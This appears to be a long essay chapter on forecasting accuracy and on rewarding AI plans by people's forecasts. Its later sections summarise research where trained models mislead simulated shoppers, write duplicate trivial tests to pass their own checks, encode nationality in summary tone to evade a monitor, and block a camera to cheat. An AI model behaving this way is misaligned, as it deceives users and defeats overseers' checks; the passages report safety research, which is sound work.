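People can see the numbers and still count the same evidence twice. Suppose the city's texts start with a 30% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 7, and two reports of past campaigns each triple the odds. The odds become 27 to 7, a 79% chance. If the second report merely repeats the trial described in the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds should be 9 to 7, a 56% chance.

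*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) shows how hard it is to split a forecast into independent parts. It includes a prompt for splitting a forecasting question into "independent (or semi-independent) factual components" that together determine the answer. The prompt's example splits the question of whether a company will go bankrupt into questions that include the company's revenue and whether the broader market is favourable. Those two are linked, because a bad market lowers revenue.

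### What the list leaves out

All the calculations so far assume that the parts cover the whole. Engineers often analyze a system with a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a branch is missing.

In one study, experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons a car won't start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 such cars and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the branches. Those mechanics should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. If the missing branches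 had accounted for 40 cars, 20 would have gone to "all other problems" and the rest to causes still on the page. The effect was much stronger in people who weren't mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reported a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

Omitted causes of failure are a serious problem for a judge who reads only the proposer's plan. If Alice lists six ways the flu campaign could fail and omits the likeliest, the judge will probably think the six cover most of the risk. Debate helps because Bob can name the missing cause and is rewarded for doing so. But a failure that neither system foresees stays off the list.

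### More branches, more probability

Fischhoff and colleagues found something else that Bob could exploit. When they presented one branch as two separate branches, people judged it more important.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

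P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event as more likely when its description spells out the parts. They tend to judge "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" at least as likely as "homicide", and if they judge the two parts separately, the sum tends to be at least as high again. Naming the parts may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or make those cases more vivid. So if people judge several mutually exclusive outcomes one at a time, the probabilities will usually add up to more than 100%.

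In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) described college students to 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants were told that each college student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and were given the name of one course the student had taken. They judged the probability of each major separately, with questions about different courses mixed together. The probabilities for the four majors should have totalled 100%, but 108 of the 115 participants gave totals above that. Earlier studies cited in the paper found the same pattern in physicians and options traders.

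They also found that more supportive evidence pushed the totals further above 100%. Statistics and Western civilisation, which are typical courses for all four majors, produced higher totals than French literature or physics. Their explanation is that when the evidence for economics is strong, people think less carefully about what "not economics" includes. Suppose each of the four majors has a support of 1, and people judging one major count only 75% of the support for the other three. Each major then gets 1/(1 + 0.75 × 3), or 31%, and the total is 123%. If a new fact doubles the support for every major, and people now count only half the support for the others, each gets 2/(2 + 0.5 × 6), or 40%, and the total rises to 160%. The new fact favours all the majors equally, so it should not have changed any of the probabilities. A debate could have the same effect if both sides keep adding relevant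 material.

Such totals are hard to notice in factored cognition, since a different person may judge each outcome without seeing the others. A program can add up the probabilities, though, and there is good evidence that correcting the contradictions improves accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusts an AI forecaster's answers to related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, so that they agree. Across 1,587 questions, this cut inconsistency between questions and their negations by about 90%, and the Brier score fell from 0.152 to about 0.138.

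Forecasts that add up to 100% can still give outcomes the wrong weights. Suppose a judge gives each of four outcomes 40%, and the program scales them down to 25%. Alice splits the outcome she favours in two, and the judge gives each half 25%. The five figures total 170%, so after scaling her outcome has 50/170, or 29%. She gains four points without offering any evidence, and she can split it again. Bob can lower an outcome's share by splitting it into its least likely versions. In other experiments, describing an event through weakly supported examples lowered its judged probability.

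This effect also seemed to help with the planning fallacy. Moher cites support theory as the reason to expect that listing the steps of a task would lengthen time estimates. According to the guide for intelligence analysts, building a detailed scenario for an unlikely event usually leads analysts to take it a little more seriously, but the exercise doesn't show how much more seriously they should take it.

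### The Space Shuttle

To forecast the Space Shuttle's risks, NASA split it into a very large number of parts. According to a review by the National Academies, the agency classified each critical item by the worst that could happen if it failed. Items whose failure could lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle went into the most serious class. NASA policy forbade flying with these items, so for each one the agency wrote a rationale for keeping it and then decided whether to grant a waiver.

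This process produces a decision about each item but no probability of failure for the whole flight. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 such items, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it on any flight. A reviewer might reasonably accept any one of them, but together they would destroy the vehicle on about one flight in ten.

According to the space history site collectSPACE, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 when the fleet began flying, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have flown a shuttle every day for about 270 years before expecting to lose one. If a shuttle had 1,000 independent critical items, each would have had to fail less than once in 100 million flights, which no test programme could confirm. The physicist Richard Feynman criticised these calculations in detail after the Challenger disaster of January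 1986, according to Big Think. NASA had also provided no way for crews to escape on flights after the test flights because it had concluded that the test flights would resolve all the unknowns, which amounts to assuming that the list of failures was complete.

NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at earlier milestones. According to collectSPACE, it put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. Both risks were far higher than either original estimate.

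If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger, so they may be somewhat too high, or NASA was lucky. Managers could learn little from the successes in any case. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights rule out only failure rates above about one in eight, so the record was consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000 and with a risk of 1 in 10. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was about 22% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 and 0.025% at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. One disaster was enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10.

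The later analysis also split the Shuttle into parts, but by then its engineers had decades of data on how those parts behaved and knew of dangers that nobody had listed at the start.

### When splitting helps

Splitting a forecast helps when someone knows the parts better than the whole, the list of parts is complete, and either the parts don't depend too much on one another or the questions spell out the dependence. The city's flu texts only partly meet these conditions.

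The effect of the texts is well known for patients with an appointment this autumn. The UCLA trial found a gain of about 1.7 percentage points for them. If they make up a fifth of the 100,000, the texts should produce about 20,000 × 0.017, or 340, extra shots. Bob could present this as the whole calculation, and a judge who checked each number would find nothing wrong. But it leaves out everyone who would see the text and walk into a pharmacy. Alice could apply the Walmart result to the whole list and get 2,000 extra shots, and her numbers would pass the same check.

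A split that covers every patient has two groups, those with an appointment and those without. For the 80,000 without one, the Walmart trial suggests a gain of up to two percentage points and the UCLA trial suggests roughly none, so they add between zero and 1,600 shots. With the 340 shots from patients who have appointments, the total is between 340 and 1,940. Both groups face the same flu season, but a shared error doesn't compound because their shots are added rather than multiplied.

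The judge could also split the 80,000 people by age, distance to a pharmacy or whether they had a shot last year. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how finely to split when a forecaster estimates an average for each case and weights it by its probability. Smaller groups can explain more of the variation, but each needs its own estimate from less data. Here the two trials disagree about the whole group, so splitting has only narrowed the dispute to how people without an appointment will respond to a text.

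## How well do people predict what an action will do?

The dispute over the city's flu texts has come down to how people without an appointment will respond. Researchers can measure how good people are at such forecasts by asking them to predict an experiment's result before anyone knows it. The experiment goes ahead whatever they predict, so even pessimistic forecasts can be checked against the result. Researchers have started to ask AI models similar questions, as in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), but the figures below are all for people.

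The Social Science Prediction Platform, a public website where researchers post their studies and anyone can predict the results, has a large collection of such forecasts. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of the projects. More than 4,700 people took part, according to the platform's *Newsletters*.

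On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Suppose three programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the average forecasts are 3, 5 and 7. Every forecast is too high, but anyone who knew the pattern could correct them by subtracting one and halving the result. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a correction of this kind, which they call shrinking, and they give extra weight to people whose other forecasts were accurate.

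Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in a study's field did no better than other forecasters. Forecasters who felt confident were less accurate than those who didn't, which is a problem for any method that gives confident judges more weight.

### Guessing that nothing will happen

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compares forecasts by 640 professionals with crude rules such as "the intervention has no effect". Three of its five datasets concern nudges, which are small changes in how a message or form presents a choice. The penalty in the table is the squared difference between forecast and result, averaged over forecasts.

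| What people forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Forecasters' penalty | Penalty for always saying zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week, 53 nudges | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu shots per 100 people, 22 Walmart texts | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Percentage-point gain, 126 trials by two American nudge units | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 7.5 |

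In each case, someone who knew nothing about the subject and always predicted zero would have been more accurate than the typical professional. The middle row shows the Walmart trial that the city's plan relies on.

The penalty combines the error that forecasters share with their scatter around their own average, and averaging their forecasts removes only the scatter. In the Walmart trial, the shared error was 2.4 points, which adds about 5.8 to the penalty. Nearly all the rest is scatter, and with 24 forecasters, a few wild guesses could have caused most of it. The average forecast would therefore have been far more accurate than the typical forecaster's, but still less accurate than a forecast of zero. In the gym study, the shared error makes up about 5.4 of the 6.0 penalty, so averaging would hardly have helped.

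Always predicting zero is still a bad way to make decisions. It would stop a city from sending texts that are worthwhile at a cent each, whereas the professors' overestimate of 4.5 points would lead the city to send them. Overestimates do more damage when the plan is expensive. If a campaign for 100,000 people cost $300,000, each extra shot would cost $67 based on the professors' forecast but $143 based on the measured effect.

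In the nudge-unit study, people who had run more than five such trials overestimated the gain by 2.2 points, compared with about 3.6 points for people who had run none, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Bowen suggests one reason for the optimism. One nudge in the gym study told people they were "gritty". Someone forecasting its effect thinks about the message and tends to forget the work schedules, moods and weather that determine how often people exercise over the next four weeks. If that is right, factored cognition could make the mistake worse, because it gives each person a single question without its context.

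Plans often depend on what worked in one place also working in another. One of Bowen's remaining datasets tests about the easiest form of this, whether a repeated experiment gives the same result. Researchers repeated 100 published psychology experiments, and 76 psychologists forecast whether 44 of the findings would hold up. On average, they gave a finding a 54% chance of holding up, but the true rate was about 32%. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Replication forecasts still contain some information. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.47 between the average forecast of whether a study will replicate and what happens, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

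### Free rides to the pharmacy

From May to July 2021 the White House worked with Uber and Lyft to offer Americans free rides to COVID vaccination sites. Nobody evaluated the programme. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested a similar offer in autumn 2022, in an experiment with 3.66 million patients of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. All the patients had already had their first course of the vaccine. Some received no message, most received one of seven sets of reminders about a new booster, and 50,000 received a reminder with a free return trip by Lyft.

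The team then showed the messages to 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs and 199 members of the public, told them how many patients got the booster within 30 days without a message, and asked them to estimate how many did after each message.

| | No message | Reminder only | Reminder and free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, public | (told 5.3%) | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Median forecast, experts | (told 5.3%) | 8.7% | 11.9% |
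| Result | 5.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The forecasters heard 5.3% and the result is 5.1% because the team later changed which patients it counted. The experts' estimates of the gain were two to seven times too high, and the public's were six to 21 times too high.

Milkman and colleagues point out that the experts' forecast for reminders, a gain of about three points, would have been reasonable in earlier trials, where far more people were getting vaccinated anyway. At CVS, only one patient in twenty was. Forecasters who knew the Walmart trial could have gone wrong in either direction. Its texts raised uptake by two points, twice the gain at CVS. That was a 6.8% increase over the starting level, which at CVS would have meant a gain of only 0.35 points, a third of the real one. Even with a correct past result, the forecast depended on whether they carried over the gain in points or the percentage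 increase.

Neither group ranked the messages well. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.24 for the experts and −0.01 for the public. Some of this error is understandable, because the best message beat the worst by only 0.26 points, too small a gap to expect anyone to rank them accurately. The mistake about the rides is harder to excuse, because both groups put them clearly first, and a city choosing between rides and plain texts would have paid for the rides on either group's advice.

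### Which of two policies is better?

People do better when they can start from results in the same setting. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, under 18 conditions that ranged from cash payments to comparisons with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the average score in the other 15. The typical expert's forecast was off by 8% of the score, and the average of all the experts' forecasts was off by 5%. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. Averaging as few as five experts' forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

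DellaVigna and Pope also found that undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the conditions as accurately as the experts did. An individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one, compared with about 0.8 for the ranking from a whole group's average forecasts. The correlation for the online workers' average was 0.95, against 0.83 for the experts'. The workers mostly misjudged how many points people score in general, which shifted all their forecasts together without changing their order.

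Bowen's reanalysis makes the experts' success look less impressive, because a straight line drawn between the three results they had already seen predicted about as well as the typical economist. The economists expected psychology to matter more than it did. For example, they thought that paying people two weeks late would lower the score by 71 points, but the score fell by 25.

Many decisions only require picking the better of two options. Nicholas Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on subjects including psychotherapy, employment and COVID vaccination. For each pair of policies, he checked whether the forecasts correctly identified the more effective one. Individual experts were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The average forecast of ten experts was right 83%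 of the time, and that of 30 experts 86%, or 92% for pairs whose effects clearly differed.

Those figures suggest a limit to how accurate a crowd can be. If every expert had an independent 65% chance of being right, a majority vote of ten would be right about 83% of the time, as Otis found for averages of ten. But a vote of 30 would be right about 95% of the time, well above 86%. A vote isn't quite the same as an average, and some pairs are harder than others, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that experts share some of their mistakes, which adding more experts doesn't remove.

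Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers with more than 3,000 outcomes and reached a more cautious conclusion than Otis. They tried six ways of combining forecasts to choose between two policies, and only some did better than guessing. They give the example of an experiment on how often people return a lost wallet.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
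| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted exactly how often people would return the fullest wallet. But they expected people to return it slightly less often than an empty one, and people returned it far more often. A judge asked only about the fullest wallet would have given a perfect answer while misunderstanding why people return wallets.

### Who should the judges be?

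Most studies find that laypeople are worse than experts at predicting how large an effect will be. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to forecast the results of an education policy experiment with 3,133 participants. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and the policy's effect. Giving them a well-chosen number to start from, or paying them for accuracy, improved their forecasts about as much as a university education would, but they remained much less accurate than the economists. Developers who use ordinary raters as judges could adopt both methods cheaply.

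Experts also differ in the kind of mistake they make. *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions* (Chua, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people with the results of an experiment on 32,059 participants. The experiment tested 75 possible effects of interventions meant to reduce hostility between supporters of different American parties, and their support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence. Academics and practitioners both beat the public, but academics recognised more of the interventions that didn't work and practitioners more of those that did. A supervisor of AI systems usually does less damage by rejecting a useful plan than by approving a bad one, which favours judges like the academics. Their strength was in spotting interventions that do nothing, though, and a supervisor mostly worries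 about plans that do harm.

Accuracy also depends on what people are forecasting. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a trial of climate messages in 63 countries. In an accompanying experiment, academics and members of the public forecast the results for the American participants. Academics were better at predicting changes in beliefs and support for policies, but neither group predicted the effect on behaviour, measured by tree planting, as accurately as rules such as "no effect". *Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a similar exercise with 1,034 forecasters and seven messages about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, but every group of forecasters overestimated the effects, most of all for Democrats, on whom the messages had little effect. These results are discouraging for human checking of plans, since plans usually aim to change what people do.

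A forecasting experiment about a trial in Pakistan tested whether splitting the question would correct forecasters' optimism. In the trial, provincial politicians recorded messages that an automated system played to constituents over the phone, sometimes with a question they could answer by pressing a key. The calls had no effect on what people thought of the politicians or the government. Researchers asked 280 academics, students and policy researchers to forecast the trial's results, and their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

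Some of the 280 forecasters first had to estimate how many households would pick up the phone and how many of those would answer the question. Both average estimates were just over 50%, which was about 25 points too low for picking up and about 25 points too high for answering. Making these estimates first made no difference to the forecasts of the final effect. When the researchers revealed that a smaller pilot had found no effect, only the people who did not claim expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts as expected.

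### One idea in ten

Software companies are often wrong about whether a change will improve their products, even though they know those products, can measure a change within weeks, and have done so thousands of times. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. At Microsoft, about a third of ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). Other reported success rates are lower. *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, from the testing software vendor GrowthBook, lists 15% for Bing and 10% each for Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com. *1000 Experiments Club*, from another vendor, AB Tasty, reports that 20 of 250 ideas for improving search at Airbnb had a positive effect.

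The teams may forecast well despite a 10% success rate. Testing is cheap, so a team can sensibly try an idea that it gives one chance in ten, and the easy improvements to a mature product are already gone. Airbnb's 20 successes raised bookings by 6%, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, Kohavi and Dmitriev say that teams build features because they believe in them, and the third of Microsoft's ideas that did harm can't all have been deliberate long shots. Teams also miss good ideas. Nobody appreciated the value of one change at Bing until a test showed that it raised revenue by 12%.

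Some apparent successes are also luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. A typical test detects 80% of those, so 80 show up as successes. Of the 900 that don't work, about 2.5%, or 22, will look like successes by chance. So about 22 of the 102 apparent successes are false, which is how GrowthBook calculates a false positive risk of 22%. A judge who relies on a record of past successes will therefore count some ideas that didn't work as successes.

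A company can tolerate these odds because it tests each change before keeping it, but a judge who approves a plan based on the forecasts it was broken down into doesn't have that safeguard.

### Projects that happen only once

Experiments with thousands of participants are a favourable test of forecasting, because researchers choose questions they can answer quickly and cleanly. Development projects are messier. *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, by David McKenzie and Edward Miguel, describes a trial of three programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia. The programmes achieved less than experts had predicted. Local experts also overestimated how much migration there would be without the programmes. The Gambia had the highest rate of irregular migration in Africa when the researchers designed the trial, but a change of government,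 new European asylum laws and the pandemic then reduced it, and local experts continued to believe it was much higher than it was. In Sierra Leone, another team tested three ways of paying community health workers, and the one that worked best was not the one most forecasters had picked.

Environmental impact statements are even closer to the smallest forecasts in a plan, because they predict what a mine or dam will do to its surroundings and officials use them to decide whether to allow it. Ralf Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, compared the quantified predictions with later measurements and found an average accuracy of 44%. Accuracy averaged 53% where the damage was no worse than predicted but 33% where it was worse, which is when officials most needed accurate predictions.

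Accuracy also falls as forecasts reach further ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year and came close to random guessing on questions three to five years out. Some people are reliably better forecasters than others. In Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, the best forecasters usually stayed near the top. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a model that combined traits such as intelligence and open-mindedness with training, teamwork and effort had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which explains about 40% of the variation between forecasters.

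Effects can also fade, which makes longer-term forecasts harder. According to *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), 45% of the gym programmes increased visits during the four weeks they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. A judge who correctly forecast that a programme would work during those weeks would usually have been wrong to expect the effect to last.

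Forecasts of general trends are less relevant to plans, since nobody is acting to bring the trend about, but they show how well people predict change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2024) reports that social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average, or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they had expertise in the topic, or if they used simple models and earlier data.

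In a fast-changing field, people can expect too little, which is the opposite of their mistake about nudges. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

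Human forecasts are harder to correct because people err in different directions on different kinds of questions. Shrinking forecasts toward a small effect helps with text messages and gym visits, where people reliably expect too much. The same correction would have lowered forecasts of AI progress that were already too low. A supervisor has to know which way people err on a given kind of question, and can learn that only from a good number of similar questions that have already resolved.

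### Leaves that people can judge

So people are a reasonable source for some forecasts in a plan. A supervisor should average the answers of about ten people, ask about a familiar kind of action whose effect will appear within months, and ask which option is better rather than how much each will achieve. Even then the ranking can be wrong, as it was with the free rides.

A plan often needs an estimate of the effect's size, though, because the judge has to compare a gain with its cost. Sometimes the judge can instead ask whether the gain exceeds a threshold, such as the 0.1 points that might be enough to justify the city's texts. Forecasters who expect 4.5 points when the truth is 2 will still be right that the gain exceeds 0.1. The threshold stops helping when it falls inside the range of plausible effects, as it would for a campaign that needed three points to pay for itself.

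All these studies share a major limitation for supervising AI. People designed the interventions, usually by adapting methods their colleagues already knew, and the forecasters could understand why each one might work. The designers also didn't choose interventions to appeal to the forecasters. Nobody has measured how well people predict the effects of plans made by a planner more capable than they are, which is the situation debate and amplification are meant for. Such a planner would have good reasons to propose steps without close precedents, leaving the forecasters and anyone correcting their forecasts without similar cases to go by.

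## What does an AI learn when it is rewarded by people's forecasts?

Nobody was trying to persuade the forecasters in these studies. An AI system in training, however, is rewarded for optimistic forecasts if people rate its plans before the results are known, because the ratings then depend on what people expect. Training reinforces whatever earned a high rating, so the system can learn to make better plans or to make people expect more from the same plans.

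Ratings based on people's forecasts are called foresight feedback, and ratings given after people see the real or simulated consequences are called hindsight feedback. In 2025, two research groups studied how foresight feedback can go wrong. Researchers at Princeton wanted raters to see the consequences first, while researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to keep the consequences out of the reward.

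### A chatbot that sells televisions

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe both kinds of feedback with one formula and change only whose beliefs go into it. Let *U* be how well things turn out for a user after a conversation with an AI system. Then

foresight value = expected *U*, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected *U*, given what a separate model of the world predicts

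The system's words shape the user's beliefs, so the system can raise the foresight value without helping the user. If the separate model never sees the conversation, the system can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

They tested this in a simulated online shop. A customer chooses among three products and needs one feature at the lowest price. In one example the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has listings that show 8K resolution for televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) but give no resolution for B ($1,010). The customer asks the chatbot questions, then buys a television or leaves. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price for a product with the feature, divided by the price paid. Television C therefore scores 1, A scores 0.77 and B scores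 −1.

A language model played the customers. In each of 10,000 training comparisons, it talked to two shops' chatbots and picked the one whose service it preferred. For foresight feedback, it made this pick immediately after choosing a product. For hindsight feedback, it first found out whether the product had the feature. In the television example, a chatbot trained on foresight feedback recommended B as the cheapest 8K set, while one trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

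| Feedback in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on foresight feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Utility is below zero only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought such a product.

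The researchers then had 200 people shop with two chatbots trained in the same two ways. People rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers later found out whether their product met the requirement, and they could return it.

| Feedback in training | Rating right after deciding (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
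| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would see almost no difference, and the small difference there is favours the misleading chatbot.

The training relied on simulated customers, so it matters whether they resemble real ones. In each of ten scenarios, the model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

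With hindsight feedback, the chatbot could still mislead customers who learned only about the product they bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said the $950 model was the only choice. The customer later learned that its racks were adjustable, but never learned about the cheaper model.

### What the simulation has to know

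Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated consequences needn't be accurate. If the simulation is wrong, it is wrong whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. Their results give this some support, since utility still averaged 0.12 when they used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes.

But whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer asks. For the city's flu texts, the simulation would have to predict how patients will respond, so the raters would be reacting to another forecast. Showing raters the simulated outcome removes the reward for overselling the plan to them, but the system is still rewarded for proposing whatever the simulation overestimates. If the simulation overestimated the effect of free rides, as the behavioural scientists in the CVS trial did, the system would learn to propose them.

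The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the comparison between two systems is off by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. If γ is 0.9, the bound is about three times the range of rewards after 10 steps, which is no use, and about 5% of the range after 50. A simulation of the COVID reminders at UCLA Health that stopped after four weeks, for example, would have shown a statewide gain that soon all but vanished.

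### Approval instead of outcomes

The DeepMind researchers were worried about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, concentrate on hacks that take several steps, none of which would pay off alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, encourages these hacks because it credits each action with everything that follows. The system learns to choose the action that maximises

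reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces the second term. The system maximises

reward now + approval now

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can ask the system to explain itself, or even commission a research project, but must not use what the action actually led to.

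In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model earned up to 0.1 points for good tests and up to 1 point for the share of tests its code passed. Suppose its code passes all ten tests if they are copies of one easy test, but only eight if they are varied. Apart from some small penalties, the credit for writing the tests is as follows.

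| Tests | Points for tests | Points for code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Unlike MONA, ordinary training favours copies of the same test. In the experiment, the ordinarily trained model was given a sorting problem and wrote ten identical tests using a list already in order, with a "solution" that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. MONA led to lower rewards in training but produced code that did better on tests the researchers had held back.

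In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

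The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that without alerting the monitor, because it hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. Given an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned that an English applicant had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

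Farquhar and colleagues' third environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the game. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data from one set of runs, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

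### How good the approval has to be

The agent's overseer on the grid knew the value of every move. Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happened when they added random noise to the overseer's estimates. As the noise grew, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task, which made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning length at which the agent usually did the task without cheating. But at high noise, some agents cheated more than they did with no approval at all.

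Random noise is a mild test because it doesn't push the agent in any particular direction. But people's forecasts often err in the same direction, as they did about free rides, so a system trained on people's approval would learn to propose free rides without having to manipulate anyone.

Heath tested a learned overseer. One small model estimated how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference served as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The overseer also needed examples of cheating to learn from, which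 a supervisor may not have if the system's tricks are hard to recognise.

An obvious way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen model, which training didn't change, made the loan decision, and the score for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The model being trained quickly learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and loan decisions again depended on nationality.

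They rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. The table applies their ranking to the city's plan.

| How the overseer rates the step "text the patients" | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help them finish the plan their own way | Excludes plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be | Relies on the overseer's forecast |
| Uses a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may expect a trick to score well and not report that it is a trick |
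| Finishes the plan themselves in a simulation and scores the result | The system can steer the overseer, as in the loan experiment |
| Has the AI system finish the plan in a simulation | Rewards nearly the same hacks as ordinary training |
| Has the AI system carry out the plan and counts the shots | Is ordinary training |

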